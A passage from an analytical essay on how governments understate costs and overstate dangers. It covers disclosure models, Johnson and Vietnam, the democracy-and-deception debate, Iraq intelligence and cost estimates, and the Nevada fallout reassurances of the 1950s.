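A cleverer sceptic would pay attention to what leaders leave out. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that this scrutiny can force full disclosure. Suppose five ministers have projects ranging from very cheap to very expensive, and each can either publish a verified estimate or stay silent. If all five stay silent, voters will assume that each project has an average cost, so the minister with the cheapest project publishes. That raises the average cost of the remaining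 projects, so the minister with the next cheapest publishes too. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, continues until only one project has no published estimate, and voters correctly infer from its minister's silence that it is the most expensive.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the argument on 324 people in a laboratory. In each round, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. In theory, senders should reveal any number above 1, and receivers should guess 1 whenever they hear nothing.

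About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 revealed their number, but most senders with a 2 kept quiet. Silence helped them because receivers guessed too high when no number was revealed. Receivers knew that senders with a 1 would hide it, but underestimated how often senders with a 2 or 3 would reveal theirs, so they thought hidden numbers were higher than they usually were. Behaviour eventually matched the theory in only one version of the experiment, in which players switched roles and learned the true number after each of the 45 rounds. Telling players the overall disclosure rates late in the session did not have the same effect.

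Jin and colleagues think buyers will stay naive about things they rarely buy, such as houses and cars. Voters deciding on a war have even less chance to learn. They may face such a decision once a decade, and the records that would show what the leader was hiding often stay secret for longer than that.

Unravelling can also fail when voters are perfectly rational, if they can't tell whether a leader has an estimate. Suppose that half of 100 proposals are cheap and half are expensive, and that leaders have reliable estimates for only 50 of them, again split evenly. The 25 leaders with low estimates publish them. The 25 with high estimates stay silent, and so do the 50 with no estimate. Of these 75 silent leaders, 25 have cheap proposals, so a rational voter who hears nothing puts the chance of a cheap policy at one in three. If voters knew that every silent leader had an estimate, they would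 put it at zero. Leaders with high estimates therefore benefit because voters can't distinguish them from leaders who have none.

Johnson benefited in the same way in July 1965, because listeners could reasonably suppose that the government had no troop estimate for 1966.

This also gives leaders a reason not to find out the cost. Jin and colleagues cite a 1985 result by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite, who showed that a seller may choose not to test a product so that customers can't later demand the results. An official who tells her staff not to put a cost estimate in writing does much the same thing. Another paper they cite, by Michael Grubb, explains that someone might hold back good news too, because publishing a favourable figure this year makes silence look suspicious next year. A government can avoid this problem by refusing on principle to release any military estimate, since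 voters can then infer almost nothing from its silence.

*No news is good news* models companies that risk lawsuits if they withhold bad news. Investors expect these companies to disclose bad news, so they find silence reassuring, and a company that is hiding something can benefit by staying silent. If governments are similar, a disclosure rule that people trust but officials often evade could leave the public more complacent than having no rule.

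### Persuading people with true reports

Leaders can also win approval for expensive policies by controlling what gets studied, even if they report every result truthfully and the public understands what they are doing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves this with the example of a prosecutor who chooses which tests and witnesses to use but must report the outcome honestly to a judge. The example works with the same numbers for a leader and a public.

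Suppose a policy has a 30% chance of being cheap, and the public approves it only if that chance is at least 50%. With no further information, the public rejects the policy. If the leader commissions a study that always identifies the true cost, the public approves the policy only when it is cheap, which is 30% of the time.

The leader can do better with a less accurate study. Every cheap policy gets the verdict "affordable", but so do three in seven expensive ones. Out of 100 policies, all 30 cheap ones and 30 of the 70 expensive ones get this verdict. The public knows that half of these 60 policies are expensive, but it approves them all because a 50% chance that a policy is cheap is just enough. (The model assumes that a public on the borderline does what the leader wants.) The other 40 policies get the verdict "expensive", which is always correct.

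A study like this needn't contain any false statements. It might report spending accurately but count only the first two years, so that every cheap policy passes, along with expensive ones whose costs come later.

The leader's study doesn't make the public right any more often. If the public rejected all 100 policies without reading the study, it would be right about the 70 expensive ones. When it follows the study, it correctly approves the 30 cheap policies and rejects 40 of the expensive ones, so it is again right about 70. With an accurate study, it would be right about all 100.

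The most approval a leader can get this way is the initial probability divided by the public's threshold, here 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. This is because a rational audience's beliefs after hearing the evidence must average out to its belief beforehand. The public ends up at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at zero in the other 40%, which averages to 0.3. If the public insisted on a 75% chance that the policy was cheap, approval could reach only 40%. Tougher standards of proof therefore reduce the leader's advantage, but it disappears completely only if the public demands certainty.

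The model's main weakness when applied to governments is that it assumes the leader cannot distort or hide the study's result. Governments suppress reports fairly often, and a rational public that suspected this would trust the favourable ones less. Kamenica (2019) notes that the model gives the same outcome if the leader publicly chooses how much to find out and can then decide which verifiable findings to release. That is closer to how a ministry works, though ministries seldom choose publicly how much to find out.

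In the model, a leader can manipulate people who make no mistakes, but leaders also benefit from the mistakes that real publics make. The Pentagon's 1966 budget is an example of the second kind, even though Congress knew that it assumed the fighting would end by June 1967. That assumption produced a low figure whether the war was going to be short or long, so a rational reader would have learned nothing from the figure. If the $10 billion estimate reassured anyone, they had forgotten the assumption or never heard of it.

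### Buying time and gambling

Wars and large projects usually involve a series of decisions, and at each one the leader has to defend what he said before. In *Papers on the War*, Ellsberg (1972) tried to work out the rules that American presidents had followed in Vietnam between 1950 and 1968. The first was not to lose South Vietnam to the communists, or seem likely to, before the next election. The second was to avoid ten drastic steps unless the first rule made them essential. Ellsberg listed the steps roughly in the order presidents would take them. Bombing North Vietnam came second, sending combat troops third, mobilising the reserves seventh and using nuclear weapons last.

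Under the third rule, a president in a crisis should reduce the risk of defeat over the next six months while breaking as few of the prohibitions as possible. Within those limits, he should try to win eventually and never appear to have given up on winning. Johnson's decision in July 1965 fits the rule well. He was already bombing the North, and he sent many more troops but did not call up the reserves.

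A president who follows these rules can't easily describe his policy in public. He would have to say that the new troops should prevent defeat for a while and that he will probably need more later, which sounds like giving up on victory. He therefore has a reason to understate the cost at every step. Because he takes the smallest step that will do, each understatement can be fairly modest, even if the total is enormous.

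Ellsberg also noticed that after each escalation, reports from the field and the expectations of senior officials drift towards the optimism that the president has already expressed in public, although intelligence estimates often do not. If he is right, a misstatement can turn into an error, because the president's internal estimate becomes less accurate until it matches his public account.

Ellsberg inferred his rules from the same decisions they are meant to explain, so their good fit is weak evidence. It is also hard to imagine an escalation that would violate them, since the president judges what is essential. His claim about growing internal optimism is easier to test, because researchers can check whether dated reports became more hopeful after an escalation.

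In 1994, the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke described a more reckless pattern, which they called *gambling for resurrection*. Voters can't see what a leader knows about a war, so they judge him by the result and remove him if he loses. The threat of removal discourages leaders from starting foolish wars, but it also gives them a reason to continue a war that is going badly.

Suppose a leader will lose office if he ends a failing war now, but will keep it if he fights for another year and wins, which has a one in five chance of happening. The country loses 10 if he stops, gains 20 if he fights on and wins, and loses 50 if he fights on and fails. Fighting on is therefore worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 50 = −36 to the country on average, which is worse than the loss of 10 from stopping, so the country should stop. But the leader continues because fighting on is his only chance of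 keeping office.

A leader in this position also has little to fear from exposure. He loses office anyway if the gamble fails, and voters may forgive him if it succeeds. The penalty in the inequality therefore falls almost to zero just when he most needs the public to believe that victory is near.

The gambler should prefer a bold move with a small chance of winning, while Ellsberg's president does only the minimum needed to avoid losing. Johnson looks much more like Ellsberg's president. He had won a landslide in 1964 and was in no danger of losing office in July 1965. His response in March 1968, when the war had badly damaged him, was close to the opposite of a gamble. He cut back the bombing of North Vietnam and announced that he would not run again.

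### Does democracy encourage deception or deter it?

Elected leaders need the public's consent more than dictators do, so they can gain more by misleading it. But reporters, opposition parties and officials who may talk also make exposure more likely and more damaging. Political scientists disagree about which effect is larger.

Mearsheimer thinks the need for consent matters more. By the Cato Institute's account, he expects leaders to be especially prone to lie about wars of choice, where there is little evidence of a serious threat. Schuessler reached a similar view in *The Deception Dividend* (Schuessler 2010). Dan Reiter and Allan Stam had argued that democracies tend to win the wars they start because leaders who need public support pick wars they can win easily. Schuessler responded that a leader who believes a difficult war is necessary might lose an honest debate, so he edges towards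 war while promising peace and arranges for the enemy to take the blame.

Schuessler's main example is Franklin Roosevelt in 1940 and 1941, before the United States entered the Second World War. During the 1940 election campaign, Roosevelt promised parents that their boys would not be sent into any foreign wars, leaving out his usual qualification, "except in case of attack". When a German submarine fired on an American warship, the *Greer*, in September 1941, Roosevelt called it clear aggression, although the navy had told him the Germans might not have known whose ship it was.

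Reiter disagreed, and the two sides debated the question in *H-Diplo/ISSF Exchange on “Democracy, Deception, and Entry into War”* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues 2013). In Reiter's view, elected leaders may well want to deceive, but they expect to be caught and punished severely for it. Open debate, a professional military and civil service, and competing parties all make exposure likely. He pointed out that Roosevelt passed up several other naval incidents he could have used to stir up anger. Newspapers were already printing accounts from sailors returning from the Atlantic. Roosevelt was also hardly acting against public opinion, since 51% of Americans in one mid-July 1941 poll wanted the navy to escort ships carrying war materials to Britain and 39% were against it.

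The historian Marc Trachtenberg replied that Reiter had considered only the harm a leader suffers if a deception is exposed. A leader weighs that harm against the benefit of deceiving, and can also reduce the risk of exposure by telling fewer people what the policy is. Trachtenberg's best evidence concerns secret talks that American and British officers began in Washington in January 1941, to plan how they would fight together if the United States entered the war. At the time, the administration was telling Congress that aid to Britain would keep America out. Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the navy, later told a congressional committee that he had set up the talks on his own initiative. Scholars did not learn that Roosevelt had authorised them until Britain opened its records in 1972.

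Roosevelt had been dead for 27 years by then. At the discount factor in the earlier example, a penalty 31 years away weighs about a thousandth as much as an immediate one, and a leader who expects to be dead may ignore it. The long delay also weakens Reiter's argument that if elected leaders could deceive easily, we would see them do it fairly often. We mostly see the deceptions that failed or that archives have since revealed.

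David Kaiser, another historian in the exchange, thought Roosevelt often failed to explain his strategy because he hadn't settled on one. In Kaiser's view, Roosevelt and his cabinet were perfectly clear about their goals and the threat they saw in Germany. As with Johnson in June 1965, indecision can excuse a leader for not predicting the future, but not for hiding decisions he has already made.

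Schuessler's 2015 book, *Deceit on the Road to War*, added Vietnam and the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He distinguished blame-shifting, in which a leader makes the enemy seem to have forced the war, from overselling, in which a leader exaggerates the stakes. He argued that leaders deceive more when they face more opposition, and rated both as high for Roosevelt, medium for Johnson and low for George W. Bush. Three reviewers assessed the book in a roundtable of the same title (McAllister, Caverley and colleagues 2017).

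The historian David Greenberg found the Roosevelt chapter the weakest. He agreed that Roosevelt hyped the *Greer* attack, but thought that "shifting blame" wrongly implied that Germany was not to blame. He also thought Roosevelt was candid when he told Americans in a broadcast that they would be "living at the point of a gun" if Britain fell. In reply, Schuessler made the good point that Roosevelt was frank about the danger but much less frank about what it would take to deal with it, since stopping Germany meant fully entering the war.

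Greenberg accepted that Johnson had deceived the public but questioned how much it mattered. Most Americans backed the early steps in Vietnam. The deception may have created that support, or the support may already have existed and encouraged Johnson to think his policy was sound. Greenberg also thought Schuessler had played down how loudly critics opposed the Iraq war before it began. He objected that all three cases come from the United States and that in each the president succeeded in going to war. He would have included a case like Barack Obama's retreat from bombing Syria in 2013, when democratic opposition seems to have stopped him.

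The political scientist Jonathan Caverley objected that much of what Johnson did was a "systemic underselling of the magnitude of American efforts" rather than blame-shifting or overselling, and so has no clear place in Schuessler's scheme. Caverley was also puzzled by the idea that presidents deceive people to sustain a war until victory, since Johnson kept his support broad by fighting in a way that made victory unlikely. Schuessler conceded that short-term political success and long-term strategic success can work against each other. A leader might still choose short-term political success, partly because the public's approval comes sooner than defeat.

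Schuessler also agreed that his cases cannot show whether democracies deceive more than dictatorships. Reiter is confident that democracies deceive less, and points to the staged provocations that authoritarian governments used to begin wars in the 1930s. He may be right about that kind of deception. In the 2013 exchange, he counted the Gulf of Tonkin incident, which led to the 1964 resolution, as the only clear case of an elected government using deception to enter a war, and left Iraq for later historians to judge. But this count could miss a president who hides how many troops he plans to send. Accountability could deter leaders from faking an attack, which is a large and provable lie, but do much less to stop them from concealing a budget or a troop plan.

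### Do voters punish leaders who mislead them?

Reiter's argument assumes that voters punish deception, while Schuessler's assumes that they forgive it after a victory. *Limited Spin* (Maxey, 2021) tested both ideas in three survey experiments in which presidents gave the public misinformation about military action. Presidents lost support for their policies when the misinformation came to light. Success reduced this loss but did not eliminate it, which counts against Schuessler's argument. Both spin and outright deceit reduced support, which is encouraging because leaders use spin far more often than lies.

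Maxey also found that people punished presidents as severely for mistakes as for deliberate deception. Such punishment gives leaders a reason to get their facts right, but no particular reason to be honest about facts they are unsure of. It may even lead a cautious leader to give no estimate.

Voters also differ a good deal in how they react. In Maxey's third experiment, Republican presidents who cared mainly about their own base had the most room to mislead. Yarhi-Milo and Ribar (2023), in *Who Punishes Leaders for Lying About the Use of Force?*, found that most people were willing to punish a president who lied about using force. But they found that people who accept lying in their own lives were much less willing, and in some cases did not punish at all. They identified these people by measuring Machiavellianism, a disposition to manipulate others, and self-monitoring, the habit of managing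 how one appears.

These experiments mostly measure the penalty *F*. Participants in a survey can read a plain statement that the president misled the country and respond a few minutes later. Exposure is then almost certain and immediate, as in the only row of the table where candour is the better choice for a leader. Maxey describes the penalties she found as short-term, so we can't infer from them how much anger would remain at an election years later.

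In practice, a leader can also deny the accusation. EGAP's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* summarises experiments in which more than 15,000 Americans read about or watched real political scandals and then saw one of several responses from the politician. Politicians who falsely dismissed the story as misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing, even among voters of the other party. The tactic worked mainly against written reports and was less convincing against video of the misconduct. Understated cost estimates usually come to light through documents, so a leader has a good chance of denying them successfully.

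## Iraq, 2002–2003: a danger overstated and a cost understated

A leader who wants a war can win support by exaggerating the danger or understating the cost. Suppose a voter backs a war only if the danger seems worse than the cost and, given a fair account, she would rate the danger at 50 and the cost at 80. The leader could win her support by convincing her that the danger is 90. He could also convince her that the danger is 70 and the cost is 60, and those two smaller distortions may be easier to defend than one large one.

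In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq to remove its dictator, Saddam Hussein. President George W. Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, said Saddam had chemical and biological weapons and wanted nuclear ones. The invaders took Baghdad within a month, found no significant stockpiles, and then spent years fighting insurgents. By July 2009 the invasion and the instability that followed had killed at least 150,000 Iraqis, according to *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* (2016), which summarises the official British inquiry Chilcot chaired.

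### Three claims about the danger

The US Senate's intelligence committee compared the administration's main prewar speeches with the intelligence available at the time. Its Democratic chairman, Jay Rockefeller, summarised the results in a Senate speech, *Prewar Iraq Intelligence* (2008). Many of the administration's statements matched the intelligence, which was itself wrong, but others went well beyond it.

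In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said that aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". She meant that Iraq would use them in centrifuges to enrich uranium. Most of the intelligence agencies agreed in a joint estimate that October that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. But the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that the tubes were not for nuclear use, and declined to give a timeline for "activities it does not now see happening". Iraq had ordered 120,000 tubes, far too many for centrifuges but a plausible number for artillery.

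The administration published part of the October estimate before Congress voted on the war. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann counts forty caveats and dissents that the administration kept secret. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the public and classified versions and found that the public one made the agencies look more confident and more united than they were. Most of the agencies shared Rice's mistaken conclusion, but the public could not tell that some of the government's own experts rejected it.

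The timing of Bush's claim about chemical weapons matters because the intelligence agencies' assessment changed that autumn. In September 2002 Bush said that Iraq "possesses biological and chemical weapons". A Defense Intelligence Agency report circulating that month said there was "no reliable information" on whether Iraq was producing or stockpiling chemical weapons. A few weeks later, in the October estimate, the agencies judged that Iraq had resumed production and probably had a stockpile. Bush's September claim therefore went beyond what the agencies could support, though if he had first made it in November, he would mostly have been repeating their error. Rockefeller makes the same distinction, faulting what Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney said about chemical weapons production before the October estimate.

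The claims about terrorism had the least support. Cheney said in September 2002 that there was "credible" reporting of a meeting in Prague between an Iraqi intelligence officer and Mohamed Atta, who led the 11 September 2001 attacks. By Kaufmann's account, the CIA and FBI had begun telling officials before April that the story was unfounded. The Senate committee also found that the available intelligence contradicted claims that Saddam was prepared to give weapons to terrorists.

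In his 2003 State of the Union address, Bush linked Saddam Hussein to the September 11 attacks without saying that Saddam had helped with them. He asked Americans to imagine the 19 hijackers "this time armed by Saddam Hussein". In polls before the war, between 45% and 66% of Americans believed that Saddam had helped with the attacks. Bush acknowledged in September 2003 that there was no evidence he had.

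### Did officials believe what they said?

Defenders of Bush and Blair usually say that both men sincerely thought Iraq had the weapons. On the weapons themselves, this defence is strong. Chilcot describes an "ingrained belief" among British officials that Iraq had kept some chemical and biological capability. On 17 March 2003, three days before the invasion, the head of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee was still telling Blair that Iraq had such weapons. David Kay, who led the American search for them after the invasion, said that everyone who went in had expected them to be easier to find (reproduced in Brookings 2016).

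Kaufmann rejects this defence. He argues that the intelligence agencies were not the source of the errors and that officials chose the assessments that suited a policy they had already settled on. Later inquiries count against his first claim. In July 2004 the Senate committee found that the agencies had themselves overstated the evidence or drawn conclusions it did not support (Northern Nevada Business Weekly, *Senate report condemns Iraq prewar intelligence*). A presidential commission said the intelligence community was "dead wrong in almost all of its prewar judgments" about Iraq's weapons (quoted in Arms Control Today, *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*). Kaufmann also cites many analysts who complained of political pressure. The commission found no evidence that pressure had changed the agencies' judgements about weapons, although Rockefeller says that officials pressed analysts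 to support a link between Iraq and the 11 September attacks.

One of Kaufmann's tests for threat inflation is whether someone makes worst-case claims about several unrelated questions at once. This pattern is some evidence of inflation, because five honest, independent mistakes, each as likely to understate the danger as to overstate it, would all overstate it only one time in 32. But the mistakes about Iraq were not independent. Anyone convinced that Saddam was hiding something would read each ambiguous piece of evidence as a sign of weapons, so a shared sincere belief could produce the same pattern.

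On Iraq's weapons, the largest gap was between the evidence and the internal estimate, and it came from error. A smaller gap separated the internal estimate from the public account, because leaders presented the probable as certain. Chilcot concludes that Blair presented his judgements about Iraq's weapons "with a certainty that was not justified". In the foreword to a dossier published in September 2002, Blair called Iraq a "current and serious threat to the UK national interest". The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq War* reports the inquiry's finding that this was Blair's own belief but not the view of the Joint Intelligence Committee. His misstatement was therefore honest, like that of the president who privately discounts her generals' request for troops.

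The internal estimate of the link with al-Qaeda was much closer to the evidence, so nearly the whole gap between the public claims and the evidence was misstatement. Sincerity is a weaker excuse here, because the agencies had told officials that they doubted the link. Some officials may still have believed in it and distrusted the CIA. The Senate committee did not try to decide, and Rockefeller says it "renders no judgment as to why" unsupported statements were made. An unnamed official quoted by Kaufmann told ABC News, "We were not lying. But it was just a matter of emphasis," which is close to a definition of spin.

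### What the war would cost

On 25 February 2003 a Senate committee asked General Eric Shinseki, the head of the US Army, how many troops the occupation would need. He answered, "something on the order of several hundred thousand soldiers". Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, told the House Budget Committee that this estimate was "wildly off the mark". *Pentagon Contradicts General on Iraq Occupation Force's Size* (Schmitt, 2003) reported that Pentagon officials expected to need about 100,000 American troops. Wolfowitz argued that Iraq had no history of ethnic strife like Bosnia's, that Iraqis would welcome the troops, and that even countries opposed to the war would help to rebuild. His point about ethnic strife was weak, since Iraqi governments had repeatedly fought Kurdish rebels.

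A Pentagon war game in 1999 had also suggested that hundreds of thousands of troops would be needed, but the United States assigned 148,000, as the Center for Public Integrity notes. The Army's official history, which the Center quotes, concluded that this force could destroy Saddam's regime but not replace it with the kind of state Washington wanted. In 2006 Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, said of Shinseki that "it turns out he was right", according to Pentagon records quoted in AlterNet's *Rumsfeld Blames the Generals for Poor Pre-War Planning* (2008). Nobody can be sure that a larger force would have succeeded, because the United States never sent one.

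The table compares estimates of what the war would cost with later totals.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $100–200 billion | Lawrence Lindsey, Bush's chief economic adviser, September 2002 | An upper limit for the war, at 1–2% of national income |
| $50–60 billion | Mitchell Daniels, budget director, December 2002 | The war, with no breakdown |
| Under $50 billion | Rumsfeld, January 2003 | The war, including any share paid by allies |
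| $60–95 billion | Internal Pentagon estimate, February 2003 | The war and its immediate aftermath, up to September 2003 |
| $10–100 billion | Wolfowitz, 27 February 2003 | The full range of scenarios in the war plan |
| $815 billion | Congressional Research Service, 2014 | Money approved up to 2014 for operations, reconstruction, embassies and veterans' health care |
| About $2.9 trillion | Brown University's Costs of War project, 2023 | Iraq and Syria, including veterans' care up to 2050 |

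Rumsfeld and Daniels briefed Bush on the internal estimate on 25 February. Two days later, Wolfowitz gave Congress a range of $10–100 billion, which contained the internal estimate but was too wide to be of much use. He also said that $95 billion was too high, and that Iraq's oil exports of $15–20 billion a year made it "just wrong" to assume that America would pay for everything. One congressman accused him of "deliberately keeping us in the dark". When Rumsfeld was asked whether he would publish a range so that the public could debate it, he said he had decided that it was "not useful".

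This attempt at concealment was not very successful. Members of the House Budget Committee already had the $60–95 billion figure, which the vice chairman said the White House had released the day before (opening statements, *Department of Defense Budget Priorities for Fiscal Year 2004*, 2003). The administration's budget contained nothing for the war, and defence officials described it as a peacetime budget. Like the Pentagon's 1966 budget for Vietnam, it rested on an assumption that everyone at the hearing could see was unlikely to hold.

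The internal estimate was also far too low for the whole war, mainly because it covered only seven months. Even its upper end was less than an eighth of the $815 billion that Congress had approved by 2014. Lindsey's upper limit, the highest of these early figures, was about a quarter of that total. There is no good evidence that Bush had a realistic estimate for a long occupation and hid it, so most of the gap between the early figures and the eventual cost came from error or from a failure to ask for such an estimate.

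The Bush administration did misstate the chance that the occupation would go badly. The intelligence agencies had warned that an invasion could destabilise Iraq and give al-Qaeda an opening. Rockefeller reports that Bush's and Cheney's statements about postwar Iraq did not reflect these concerns. Blair told the British inquiry that nobody could have known about the difficulties in advance. Chilcot disagrees, because officials had explicitly identified the risks of internal strife, Iranian interference and al-Qaeda activity before the invasion.

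Bush's government seems to have deceived itself more than Johnson's did over Vietnam. It made few preparations for the occupation despite being warned about it, and a leader who secretly expects a long, expensive occupation usually prepares for one. But the lack of preparation doesn't prove that officials believed what they told the public. They also had a reason to avoid visible plans for a long occupation, which would have shown voters that the war might be expensive.

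Blair's case for war shows how leaving out a warning can both exaggerate a danger and hide the risks of going to war. On 18 March 2003 he told the House of Commons that terrorists armed with weapons of mass destruction were "a real and present danger to Britain". His advisers had warned him that an invasion might put Iraq's weapons into terrorists' hands and would increase the threat from al-Qaeda. A voter who heard about the danger but not the warning would have thought the war would reduce a risk that, according to Blair's advisers, it might increase.

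### Why open debate did not correct the claims

In what political scientists call the *marketplace of ideas*, open debate should expose weak arguments for war, because voters pay for wars and so have good reason to examine the case for them. Kaufmann argues that this marketplace failed over Iraq mainly because the administration changed the question. For years the debate had been about whether the United States could stop Saddam from attacking his neighbours, and most experts thought it could. In 2002 officials began asking whether he would attack Americans.

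Suppose 60 voters in 100 think Iraq can be contained and oppose a war, while 40 support one. If 20 of the 60 would support a war to prevent an attack on American cities, a leader can win a majority of 60 by focusing the debate on that threat, without changing anyone's mind about containment. This focus also divided the opposition Democrats, and few politicians wanted to argue in public that a hostile dictator meant America no harm.

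The president had other advantages. He could declassify the intelligence that helped him, while anyone who leaked the rest risked prosecution. Reporters relied heavily on officials. In a study of two weeks of television news in early 2003, more than half of the 393 sources on Iraq were US officials and only 4% were Americans expressing scepticism. The 11 September attacks had also made people more willing to accept almost any promise of safety.

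Support for an invasion rose from about 50% in August 2002, when the administration's campaign began, to 66% in March 2003. This fits Kaufmann's account, but support had been as high as 74% in November 2001, so the campaign may have restored earlier support as much as it won new support. Kaufmann suspects that the earlier support was weakly held, and notes that only 46% favoured using ground troops in March 2002. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) disputes his emphasis, arguing that neither presidential power nor public fear explains why the threat inflation worked.

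Debate about the cost was even weaker than debate about the danger. Almost no one challenged the administration's claim that the occupation would be short and cheap, and Kaufmann says this makes it hard to know whether a real debate about costs would have changed anyone's mind. According to the Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions*, one reason for the silence is that American power spreads the costs of an ambitious foreign policy so widely that few people organise against it, while the groups that benefit have good reason to emphasise the threat.

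### Iraq and the aftermath of an AI disaster

Some people who work on AI safety see Iraq as a preview of how governments might respond to a disaster caused by AI. Before the September 11 attacks, the officials who wanted to overthrow Saddam were one faction among several. Iraq had nothing to do with the attacks, but they seemed to confirm that faction's view that America should use its power against hostile states. An AI disaster could also empower a faction whose plans have little to do with what went wrong. If terrorists used AI to build a weapon, for example, the people who gained influence might be those mainly worried about AI systems seizing power. They might choose bad policies or carry out good ones badly, so it would help to have workable plans ready beforehand.

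One objection is that an AI disaster might be an accident rather than an attack. Critics of the war risked seeming disloyal in 2002, but critics would face less of that pressure after an accident with no enemy to blame. This objection is sound for accidents, but not for a deliberate attack that used AI. Another objection is that the United States invaded Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989 without a shock like 11 September, so the attacks may explain less about the Iraq war than they seem to. Some critics also think the argument neglects oil.

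It is also unclear whether an AI disaster would make people afraid of a larger one. After 11 September, Bush's officials worried about attacks that could kill far more people, such as the release of smallpox in an American city. Covid-19 killed many more people than the 11 September attacks did, yet it produced no comparable push to prevent a worse pandemic. If an AI disaster did cause that fear, any faction with a plan, whether to halt AI development or to race ahead of China, would be tempted to exaggerate the danger and promise a cheap solution.

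## Official reassurance about fallout, reactors and disease

Officials who play down a technological or biological danger often say they wanted to prevent panic. Johnson hid the scale of the Vietnam War partly to get his domestic bills through Congress, but an official who fears panic can claim to be protecting the people he misleads. Four cases help test that claim: American nuclear tests in the 1950s, a 1965 study of reactor accidents, "mad cow disease" in Britain, and the first weeks of Covid-19 in the United States.

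### Fallout from the Nevada tests

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) carried out 120 nuclear tests in the Nevada desert between 1951 and 1958. It also advised people living nearby on the danger from fallout, the radioactive dust that drifted off the site.

According to *Battlefield of the Cold War* (Fehner and Gosling, 2006), the Energy Department's official history, a slight wind shift on 19 May 1953 carried fallout from a test called Harry over St George, Utah. A monitor warned local officials that residents should take cover, and by noon people were back on the streets. AEC safety staff estimated that someone in St George could receive up to 6 roentgens over a lifetime. (A roentgen is a unit of radiation exposure, and about 500 would kill half the people fully exposed to it.) That was too little to make anyone ill that week, but it was probably above the AEC's limit of 3.9 roentgens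 over thirteen weeks for people living off the site, because fallout delivers most of its dose early.

The monitor also worried that cows would eat contaminated grass and pass the radioactivity into their milk. He considered sampling milk from local dairies but bought some from shops instead to avoid causing alarm. Scientists later estimated that some children who drank contaminated milk may have received enough radioactive iodine to damage their thyroids. This iodine loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so parents could have avoided most of the danger by giving up fresh milk for a few weeks. Because the monitor feared alarming people, neither the AEC nor the parents learned how bad the problem was.

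That spring and summer about 1,420 ewes and 2,970 lambs died, out of 11,710 sheep in the area. The AEC's experts disagreed about the cause. The sheep were underfed after a very dry year, and a study at the AEC's Hanford site found no sign of radiation damage to their thyroids. But some had radiation burns on their backs and in their nostrils, and a veterinarian from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory thought radiation had "contributed to great losses". At a meeting in October, some scientists doubted the experiments explained much. An AEC physicist nevertheless persuaded nearly everyone to sign a statement that most of the evidence was against fallout as the cause.

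In January 1954 the AEC announced that radiation could not account for the deaths. Its report left out the dissenting views, which made the experts look more united than they were. The published version of the 2002 Iraq estimate later did the same.

In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission gave local people a booklet, *Atomic Test Effects in the Nevada Test Site Region*. Parts of it were fairly candid. It acknowledged that the tests had exposed some residents to potential risk, and it advised anyone caught in fallout to wash and to dust off their clothes. But it also said that nobody living nearby had been hurt, and told readers, "Your best action is not to be worried about fall-out."

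Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, went further in February 1955. He said that the hazard had been "successfully confined to the controlled area of the Test Site", and that the highest dose in any nearby community was less than a third of what the AEC allowed its workers each year. The comparison suited the AEC, but its workers were adults who had chosen the job, while children in St George were drinking local milk. An AEC committee had also recommended a much stricter limit of 3.9 roentgens a year for people off the site.

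Strauss may have believed that such low doses were harmless, so it is hard to call his statement a lie. But it was spin, and it left residents thinking that no hazard had reached them, even though an AEC monitor had sent the people of St George indoors less than two years earlier.

On the same day, the AEC released a franker report on the fallout from hydrogen bombs. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, had stressed the importance of "not arousing public anxiety", but President Eisenhower, by Strauss's account, preferred to lay out the facts "before there is an inquisition". The physicist Ralph Lapp had written an alarming article on the subject four days earlier, so the report looked like a reluctant reply and the AEC got little credit for it.

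Sheep owners sued the government and lost in 1956, after expert witnesses testified that there was no evidence that fallout was to blame. In August 1980, the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations published *The forgotten guinea pigs*. Its chairman wrote that the government had known of the health hazards to people living downwind, according to Cibola Citizen's *Requiem for RECA*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb tests* reports that the subcommittee also concluded that fallout was "more likely than not" to blame in the case of the sheep, and that the AEC had "knowingly disregarded" evidence of this. In 1982, the judge from the original trial ruled that the government had defrauded his court by withholding information, but an appeals court overturned that ruling a year later.

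This is good evidence that the AEC concealed its experts' doubts. It is weaker evidence that the AEC's leaders knew fallout had killed the sheep, because their own investigators told them in June 1953 that fallout had not caused the deaths, though it might have contributed.

In the 1990s a presidential committee on human radiation experiments (ACHRE) found that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had kept some information secret to avoid bad publicity and lawsuits, while saying in public that only national security justified secrecy. It also found that researchers studying fallout had used a cover story to collect the bones of stillborn infants. The researchers told themselves that this was not deceit, because the story was partly true.

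The harm to people is harder to count than the harm to sheep, because doctors can't tell a cancer caused by fallout from any other. By 1980 about a thousand people who had lived downwind had filed claims for damages. In 1982 Congress ordered a study of the doses that Americans' thyroids had received. A congressional investigation, reproduced in the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *National Cancer Institute's Management of Radiation Studies*, found that the study was late and did not "meaningfully inform the American public". The tests would have spread fallout even if the AEC had been candid, so its reassurances were to blame only for the harm that warnings could have prevented, such as harm from contaminated milk.

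### The reactor study of 1965

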